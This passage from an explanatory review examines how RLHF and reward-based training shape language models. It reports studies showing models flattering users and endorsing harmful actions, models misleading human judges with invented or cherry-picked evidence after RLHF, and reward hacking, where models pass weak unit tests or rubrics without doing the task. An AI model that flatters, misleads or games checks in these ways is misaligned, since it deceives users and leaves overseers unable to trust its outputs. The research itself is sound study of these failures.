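| β = 1 | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| β = 4 | 55.9% | 4.7% |
| β = 8 | 86.5% | 1.0% |

In the middle column, 60% of raters favour agreement, yet at β = 8 the model agrees with the false belief nearly seven times in eight. A modest improvement in raters' judgement, from 40% to 60% in favour of correction, would almost eliminate that agreement at the same β.

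These values of β do not correspond to particular commercial models. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

The starting model also matters because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, one that almost always corrects the belief has little agreement to amplify. In the example, a model that agreed 1% of the time would agree only 1.5% of the time after training at β = 1. This protection weakens as β increases, and at β = 8 the model would agree about 21% of the time.

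Real rewards also vary within each group, and under strong optimisation a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 1 it rises from 20% to about 26% of replies. At β = 2 it falls to 8%, because the high-scoring corrections make up most of the replies. An exceptionally persuasive false answer could have the opposite effect, so the gap in mean reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

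### Testing the prediction with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in three public reward models with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions where the user either added a mistaken guess or challenged the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. The reward models then scored all 128.

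Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models simply prefer agreement. Still, favouring agreement on about a third of questions that contain a false belief is a serious fault.

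The researchers next used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The model itself doesn't change, and a larger N means stronger selection. Only the order of the rewards matters. In the worked example, where every agreeing reply scores 0.41 more than every correction, the system would return an agreeing reply whenever the model had written at least one. If each reply has a 20% chance of agreeing, that happens 59% of the time with N = 4 (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% of the time with N = 16.

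As predicted, increasing N made the selected replies more sycophantic on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The prediction could have failed, because the replies came from a different language model from those used to measure the gap. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised starting point.

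One weakness is that the two instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their position. The supportive replies may have sounded more encouraging or assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Part of the gap could therefore reflect tone rather than position. The reward models were also small, whereas commercial developers often use much larger ones trained on private data.

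### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement during training. On prompts that contain a false belief, the reward becomes r(x, y) − λA(x, y), where λ is:

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if that is negative

The quantities m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among the agreeing and correcting replies. In the worked example, λ is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20% at any β. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should preserve as much as possible of RLHF's other improvements. It is not designed to reduce agreement below the starting rate.

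The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty works better in practice than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a signal of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can endorse a belief through what it emphasises. Under strong optimisation, a language model may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Fein and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to remove reward models' bias towards agreement by deleting a pattern from the models' internal activations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement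 with right ones or causing other harm. The same technique worked much better against the reward models' penalty on hedged answers. In research, agreement is also harder to judge because people may not yet know whether a user's hypothesis is false.

Even a penalty on something as easy to measure as length can have harmful side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model against a strong public reward model, subtracting up to eight points of reward for every 100 tokens. The average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these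 side effects.

Without the length penalty, RLHF left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels. The damage therefore came from the penalty, which was meant as a correction, and the experiment does not support the idea that optimising for preferences always makes a model less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that penalising length discourages caveats, because they take up space. Replies with fewer caveats sound more confident, a quality that reward models already favour.

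The researchers also prove that scoring a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a bias has gone or been replaced by another. To find out, developers have to optimise against the new reward and examine the resulting replies. None of the 30 published correction methods the researchers surveyed came with all the evidence this would require.

### When the score rises and quality falls

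Amplification can happen even when the reward model represents raters perfectly, whereas over-optimisation comes from the reward model's mistakes. As training optimises the learned score further, the language model comes to produce replies that the reward model overrates, and eventually the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

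Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, which avoided paying people to judge every stage of training. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the replies with the large one. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell.

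Two formulas fitted the reference score closely:

best-of-N selection: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the change in the reference score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means that the reward model's errors offset those gains sooner. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

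Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the reference score attainable at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

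Random error in the reward model would make progress slower than it looked, but it would not explain the fall. If the learned score were the reference score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of learned score would still raise the reference score by half a point on average. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model that badly misjudges replies unlike those in its training data.

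The reference in this experiment was a reward model, with whatever biases it had learned from InstructGPT's raters. A rising reference score does not guarantee greater accuracy, and developers cannot tell from the position of the peak when human judges would begin to object. But the general shape has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the reference and found that the same formula fitted methods with no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation there and may have made it worse. Researchers still lack a good rule for how much preference data is enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not identify an explicit law for it.

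### Loss of variety

The formula for the optimal model also implies that training can make a model's answers more alike. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to propose any of ten hypotheses for a puzzling result, and raters prefer one of them to each of the others 60% of the time. At β = 8, the trained model proposes that hypothesis 74% of the time, and each of the others falls from 10% to about 3%. The chance that two separate attempts produce the same hypothesis rises from 10% to 56%.

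Someone who wants a single answer may not mind the lack of variety, particularly if the raters' favourite is a good one. But a scientist forming hypotheses needs rival explanations to design an experiment that tells them apart. A researcher who asked this model the same question ten times would mostly get one idea back. Choosing the best of the ten answers could not recover a hypothesis that none of them contained.

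The standard objective scores each reply separately and does not reward variety across replies, so only the KL penalty preserves it. If the reward model scored all ten hypotheses equally, the optimal model would keep each at 10%. The loss of variety therefore comes from differences in reward, not from RLHF itself. Some of those differences are unrelated to merit. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations, averaging about 0.1, between a text's reward and how typical its wording was of particular language models. They warn that training on such rewards can favour familiar phrasing.

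Unpopular kinds of hypothesis are most at risk from this effect, so preference training could worsen the shortage of null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found. If null hypotheses began as 5% of a model's proposals and raters preferred a more exciting alternative 60% of the time, training at β = 4 would reduce their share to about 1%. If the raters were scientists who preferred the null hypothesis 60% of the time, the same training would raise its share to 21%.

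## Checking whether agreeableness has cost accuracy

The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on about a third of questions that contained a false belief. This doesn't show whether finished models have become less accurate as a result. An overall accuracy score doesn't show it either, since a model may get a question wrong because it never learned the answer or because the user suggested a wrong one. Researchers separate these causes by asking the same question in different ways.

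### Three versions of one question

Suppose a researcher asks a model which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, without suggesting an answer. The correct answer is Jupiter. In a new conversation, the researcher asks again and adds "I think it's Mercury". Finally, when the model has answered "Jupiter", the researcher replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| Test | Comparison | What a fall in accuracy shows |
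|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | The model before and after fine-tuning | A general loss of accuracy |
| Question with a wrong belief attached | The same model's answer to the neutral question | The influence of the user's belief |
| Challenge to a correct answer | The same model's answer before the challenge | Giving way without new evidence |

The influence of the user's belief is the difference between two error rates:

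sycophancy effect = error rate with the wrong belief − error rate on the neutral question

A model that gets 20 of 100 neutral questions wrong, and 35 when the user suggests a wrong answer, has a sycophancy effect of 15 percentage points. If fine-tuning then raised both error rates by 10 points, the model would be less accurate but no more sycophantic by this measure, because the effect would still be 15 points.

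Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some answers will change by chance. On average, these changes cancel out in the difference between two error rates, but not in a count of right answers that became wrong.

Challenges are harder to interpret because a user's doubt is some evidence, though weak, that the answer was wrong, and a model with low confidence in its answer might reasonably change it. Researchers should also challenge wrong answers, and should sometimes back a challenge with a good argument. Otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score, although it would be little help to a scientist with a sound objection. Claude 1.3 had the opposite fault and gave way to nearly every challenge from Sharma and colleagues.

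None of these tests identifies the cause of sycophancy by itself. To attribute it to preference training, researchers would have to run the tests on the same model before and after that training.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Many questions that people ask chatbots have no answer key, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues used human judgements as the standard in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, each of which already had a reply from a newspaper-style columnist or a popular reply from Reddit. GPT-4o then labelled every reply by whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

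The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure makes sense only as percentage points. In a version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the rates for each model on the advice questions. Among replies that took an explicit position, humans endorsed the user 39.1% of the time and the models between 77.2% and 94.3%. The models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it. A 49% relative increase would have put them at only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes the gaps between models and humans in points.

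Cheng and colleagues excluded from these rates any reply that was neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly, because people could not reliably tell those two categories apart. Such replies made up between 57% and 86% of each model's total and about 68% of the human total. When all replies are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user about 39% of the time and humans about 12%. Most models still exceeded the human rate, but two of the smaller ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen, did not clearly do so.

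The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On every post they chose, the most popular comment said yes, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one of these cases, the poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. Reddit's verdict was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

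A rate of 51% is high, but the choice of posts exaggerates the contrast with humans. The set included only posts where the top comment blamed the user, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design, and any disagreement with that comment, even a random one, counts as siding with the user. Cheng and colleagues report similar results using crowdworkers' judgements as the standard. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models' average endorsement rate was 47%.

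### How agreement affects the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat their actions as justified or unjustified. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

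| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The table shows how far approval moved the average rating on a seven-point scale, compared with disapproval. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but a single conversation still made a difference. Approval also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read an approving reply, 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

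Participants nevertheless rated approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants also trusted the approving source 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made participants less willing to apologise.

One experiment separated tone from agreement. Half the participants read replies in a warm, informal, human-like style, and half read them in a neutral, machine-like style. In each style, some replies approved of the user's conduct and others disapproved. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. In the live chat, people took more responsibility after disapproval than after approval. Courtesy can't explain this difference, because both versions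 of the model had instructions to stay polite, respectful and empathetic.

With about 800 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect of tone. A larger limitation is that no reply was neutral. The researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared approval only with disapproval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts, in which the participant may well have been right. The chats therefore show that a model's agreement influences people, but not that it made their judgements less accurate.

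### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied how tone affects the model rather than the reader, asking whether training a model to sound warmer would make its answers less accurate.

The researchers started with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. They used human ratings and an automatic measure to confirm that the models had become warmer. The automatic measure tests whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said".

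Next they tested the original and warm models on questions with known answers. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and a set of 125 questions on disinformation (conspiracy theories). The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks.

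| Questions | Increase in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| Average, neutral questions | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11 |
| User states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on neutral questions was 7.4.

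The most informative comparison is between neutral questions and questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The warm models scored about seven points below the originals on neutral questions, where there was no belief to agree with, and about 11 points below them when the user suggested a wrong answer. Greater sycophancy therefore accounts for only about four of the 11 points, and the rest is a general loss of accuracy.

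Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the loss. General damage to the models' abilities is unlikely, since their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters, down from 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

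In the best control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct and emotionally neutral style. These "cold" models ranged from three points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself damage accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, with no further training, caused smaller and less consistent losses.

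This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no human ratings or reward model, so it can't show that RLHF makes models less accurate. But it does suggest how RLHF could do so. If raters prefer warm replies and training makes the model warmer, the model may also pick up other habits that go with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model may have learned this association from human text. Alternatively, the models they started with may already have learned it from raters.

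### Do the two results conflict?

Tone made no difference in one experiment and a considerable difference in the other, but both results can be true because the experiments changed tone at different points. Cheng and colleagues gave readers finished replies whose position on the conflict was fixed, and found that a warmer style did not make that position more influential. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the style a model learned, and found that the content of its later answers changed too. A model trained to be warm may therefore offer fewer corrections, even if a warm correction works as well as a cold one.

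Warmth in the training experiment also went well beyond politeness. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the instructions for rewriting the replies. The new replies had to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, while leaving every fact unchanged. But a model trained on thousands of examples of validation may learn to validate the user's beliefs as well as their feelings.

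So neither experiment shows that courtesy reduces accuracy. A developer could test whether it does by fine-tuning one model on courteous replies that often correct the user, and another on equally courteous replies that rarely do. If only the first model kept its accuracy, the cause would be what the examples taught about disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though they did not try it.

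### Convincing people without being right

The studies above compare approval with disapproval and warm models with cold ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF itself in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They measured whether a model became more accurate after RLHF and whether people became better or worse at spotting its errors.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and one that had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a different model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Its reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

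Wen and colleagues then had people judge the results. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. For the programming task, they recruited ten students, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
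|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong outputs accepted (points) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 18.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. (The 9.4-point rise in perceived performance that *The Policy Cliff* reports comes from this study.) In the first column, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the difference can't be due to the model attempting harder questions.

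Wen and colleagues also found that, on the reading task, the models had begun to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write consistent arguments for wrong answers. The models' programs had become harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote. The researchers tried a detection method that is nearly perfect at identifying a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

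Wen and colleagues' claim that the misleading was unintended is important to their argument. Nobody instructed the models to mislead or trained them on misleading examples, and Wen and colleagues describe their procedure as standard RLHF. A 2026 blog post for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, disputes that the set-up shows unintended misleading. Some features of the design also make the result less general than the paper's title suggests.

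The programming reward is one of them. Each problem came with an average of 34 unit tests, and the reward used two. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate their judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated more strongly with the judges' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). But a developer who had all 34 tests would normally use more than two. The experiment shows what happens when a reward checks only the easy cases, which is a danger in fine-tuning but not inevitable.

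The reading task was also very hard for the judges. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and they had three. Their error rate of over 40% before RLHF suggests that many of them were close to guessing. The task may have been hard for the model too, because Llama 2 was built to process 4,096 tokens at a time, fewer than the average passage contains. If part of the passage had to be left out, the model sometimes had no way to find the right answer and could get a higher reward only by arguing more persuasively.

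The comparison of the judges' performance before and after RLHF still holds, because the time limits were the same. It supports a narrower conclusion than the title, that RLHF can make errors more convincing when correct answers are hard to produce and convincing wrong answers get the same reward. Scientific questions often meet both conditions. A reviewer with an hour to assess a long analysis is in much the same position as a judge with three minutes to check a passage. But the models were small, and the result doesn't show how often this happens when the reward is better or the task is easier.

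### Evidence that feedback can improve honesty

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) obtained a more favourable result for RLHF. They compared versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B from before and after RLHF, measuring how often each model's statements were true and how often they were helpful. A false statement could still be helpful. Both models became more truthful and more helpful.

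Neither of these models became less truthful, so RLHF doesn't always sacrifice truth to please people. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 did, although it had supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. Two models on one kind of task can't establish a general rule, but they show that preference training can improve honesty, as the amplification theorem allows when the reward favours honest replies.

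Liu and colleagues found that prompting models to reason step by step before making a statement made them more helpful but often less honest, and far more of their false statements were helpful. They estimated how much weight each model put on helpfulness, and found extremely strong evidence that reasoning increased it in four of the seven models. Llama and Mixtral tended to reason about how to help the listener, which drew attention away from whether the statement was true. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo showed that it was possible to be both honest and helpful in every trial.

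The extra reasoning came from a prompt rather than from training with verifiable rewards, so the result may not carry over to the reasoning models that developers have released since. It does show that longer reasoning doesn't automatically make a model more honest; the effect depends on what the model reasons about.

### Estimating the weight on informing and pleasing

Many polite remarks are neither plainly true nor plainly false. If a friend asks about a dull presentation, "It was terrible" is informative, "It was wonderful" is pleasing, and "It wasn't your best" is somewhere in between. An accuracy test can't do much with the last reply. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applies a psychological model of polite speech to this kind of choice. Yoon and colleagues developed it in 2020 to explain how people balance kindness and honesty.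 In simplified form, the value of a remark is:

U = ω₁ · informational value + ω₂ · social value + ω₃ · presentational value

Informational value is how well the remark conveys the truth, and social value is how good it makes the listener feel. Presentational value is how well it reflects on the speaker, who may want to seem both kind and honest. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ are how much the speaker cares about each. Another number, φ, is the balance between informing and pleasing that the speaker projects to the listener. It runs from 0, for a speaker who seems to care only about pleasing, to 1, for one who seems to care only about informing.

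Researchers can't observe these weights directly, so they collect the remarks a language model chooses in many situations and find the weights that would make those choices most likely. For example, suppose a candid remark scores 0.9 for information and 0.3 for kindness, while a flattering one scores 0.1 and 0.8. A speaker who weighs information by φ and kindness by 1 − φ values the candid remark more when φ is above about 0.38. If a model usually flatters in this situation, its φ is probably lower than that.

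The method could show that fine-tuning has shifted a model towards pleasing people, even if the model still avoids outright falsehoods. It could also show that a model has become more informative without becoming rude. But the weights summarise behaviour and do not prove that the model has motives like a person's. They are also a poor measure of factual accuracy, because a model could put a heavy weight on informing people and still be wrong about chemistry.

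### Differences between models

Cheng and colleagues, from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities, tested 11 models between March and August 2025, and the results varied a great deal between models. The table shows five of them. The first two columns of figures cover only replies that took an explicit position, and the last gives explicit endorsements as a share of all replies.

| Model | Endorsed the user, advice questions | Endorsed harmful actions | Endorsed harmful actions, share of all replies |
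|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 56.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 67.4% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% | 25.3% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3% | 70.7% | 16.7% |

Whether GPT-5 or Gemini ranks as more sycophantic depends on which replies we count. GPT-5 endorses harmful actions at twice Gemini's rate among replies that take an explicit position, but at half Gemini's rate among all replies, because it took no explicit position in 92% of cases. Those replies may still be sycophantic, since helping with a harmful plan without commenting on it may encourage the user. A single sycophancy score can therefore mislead even when the underlying data are good.

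These figures cover personal conduct, in English, judged largely by American standards, so they do not measure whether a model gives in when a user defends a mistaken theory or challenges a correct calculation. Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, and the newest model in the study was GPT-5. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the rates for models released in 2026 could be higher or lower.

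## Adding rewards for correct answers

RLHF hardly changed GPT-4's exam results. When OpenAI introduced the model in March 2023, it reported that the pretrained version averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections of a range of academic and professional exams, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI also reported that fine-tuning improved GPT-4's results on measures of factual accuracy, so the training improved more than the model's politeness.

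Calibration got worse after RLHF. On part of MMLU, the probabilities the model gave its answers differed from how often those answers were right by an average of 0.7 percentage points before RLHF and 7.4 points after it. Users don't normally see these internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated when asked was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. The model apparently still had information about its own uncertainty that those probabilities no longer reflected well. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes.

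Preference training also depends on raters who can recognise a right answer, and the students in Wen and colleagues' programming task often could not. For problems with known answers, developers found it simpler to reward the model for answering correctly.

### Replacing the rater with a program

To check a model's answer, a program has to find it in the output. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual format for mathematics, in which the model writes its reasoning between two markers and then puts its final answer in a box.

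*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a checking program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and lets developers know exactly which calculation they are rewarding. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model that made this kind of training famous. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that built it, did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power.

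*What Broke & Why* advises making a task verifiable whenever possible. This is sensible engineering, but it affects what models practise, because a chemistry question with a numerical answer is much easier to include than a choice between rival explanations for an odd result.

### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler and cheaper relative of PPO. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each prompt, so that training can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO uses the model's own average on the same question instead:

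1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the advantage of answer i is:

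Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

| Right answers out of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
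|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalise |

The model learns nothing about correctness from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. If it solves a question once in a hundred attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer, and about 15% of groups of 16. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge on difficult questions and notes that DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, discards questions on which every attempt failed. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

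Two further terms restrain each update. For each answer, GRPO maximises:

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A] − c · KL

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits that ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a right answer adds nothing more to the objective once it has become 20% more likely. The last term is a version of the KL penalty from RLHF, and c sets its weight.

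DeepSeek kept the penalty very light. It set c to 0.001, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with the latest version of the model in training. The model could therefore move far from where it started. This is less dangerous than with a learned reward model, because a program that compares two numbers works equally well however unusual the preceding reasoning is.

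### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. One answer divides the top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4. Another crosses out the two sixes and also gets 1/4. If these are the only right answers among eight, both have an advantage of +1.73, and training makes both methods more likely. A third answer that uses the correct method but makes a mistake in the last line gets −0.58, the same as an answer that makes no sense.

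A varied set of problems reduces the harm. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, so over many fractions the bad method will lose more credit than it gains. Training on final answers therefore favours any method that usually reaches the right answer on the training problems, whether it is sound reasoning or a shortcut that happens to suit them.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether another model can work out the answer from the written reasoning alone, and whether the final answer depends on that reasoning. Reasoning can have one property without the other. A model can write a tidy derivation that had no influence on its answer, or it can rely on steps too vague for anyone to check. The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes alone does not guarantee either property. This matters for science, where other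 people have to be able to check how a researcher reached a conclusion.

An obvious remedy is to reward each step of the reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried this early in the R1 project and gave it up. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and using a model as the judge brought back the problem of exploitation. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026), which trains a model on medical questions, instead uses a grading model to score the explanation. A high score earns extra credit if the answer is right and counts against the model if it is wrong. This discourages fluent explanations of wrong answers, but a lucky guess with a fluent explanation would still score well.

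Rewards of 1 and 0 don't train calibration either. A right answer gets 1 whether the model was nearly certain of it or only slightly favoured it. "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average. The medical system's scores strengthen this incentive, because a wrong answer loses one point but a reply in which the program finds no answer loses two. A careful scientist often has to say that the evidence doesn't settle a question, and this scoring discourages a model from doing so.

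Models trained to pass a check sometimes satisfy it without doing the task, because the reward depends only on whether the check passes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that satisfies the criterion "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content.

Random mistakes by the checker do less harm than predictable ones. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on one answer in ten, at random, right answers still receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is robust to erroneous rewards. But if the errors always favour a particular kind of answer, the model can learn to produce that kind of answer.

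### What the training did for DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek first applied the method to a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning, producing DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or more than five million answers in total.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Both figures are above the average for human competitors. The model also did well in programming contests and on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

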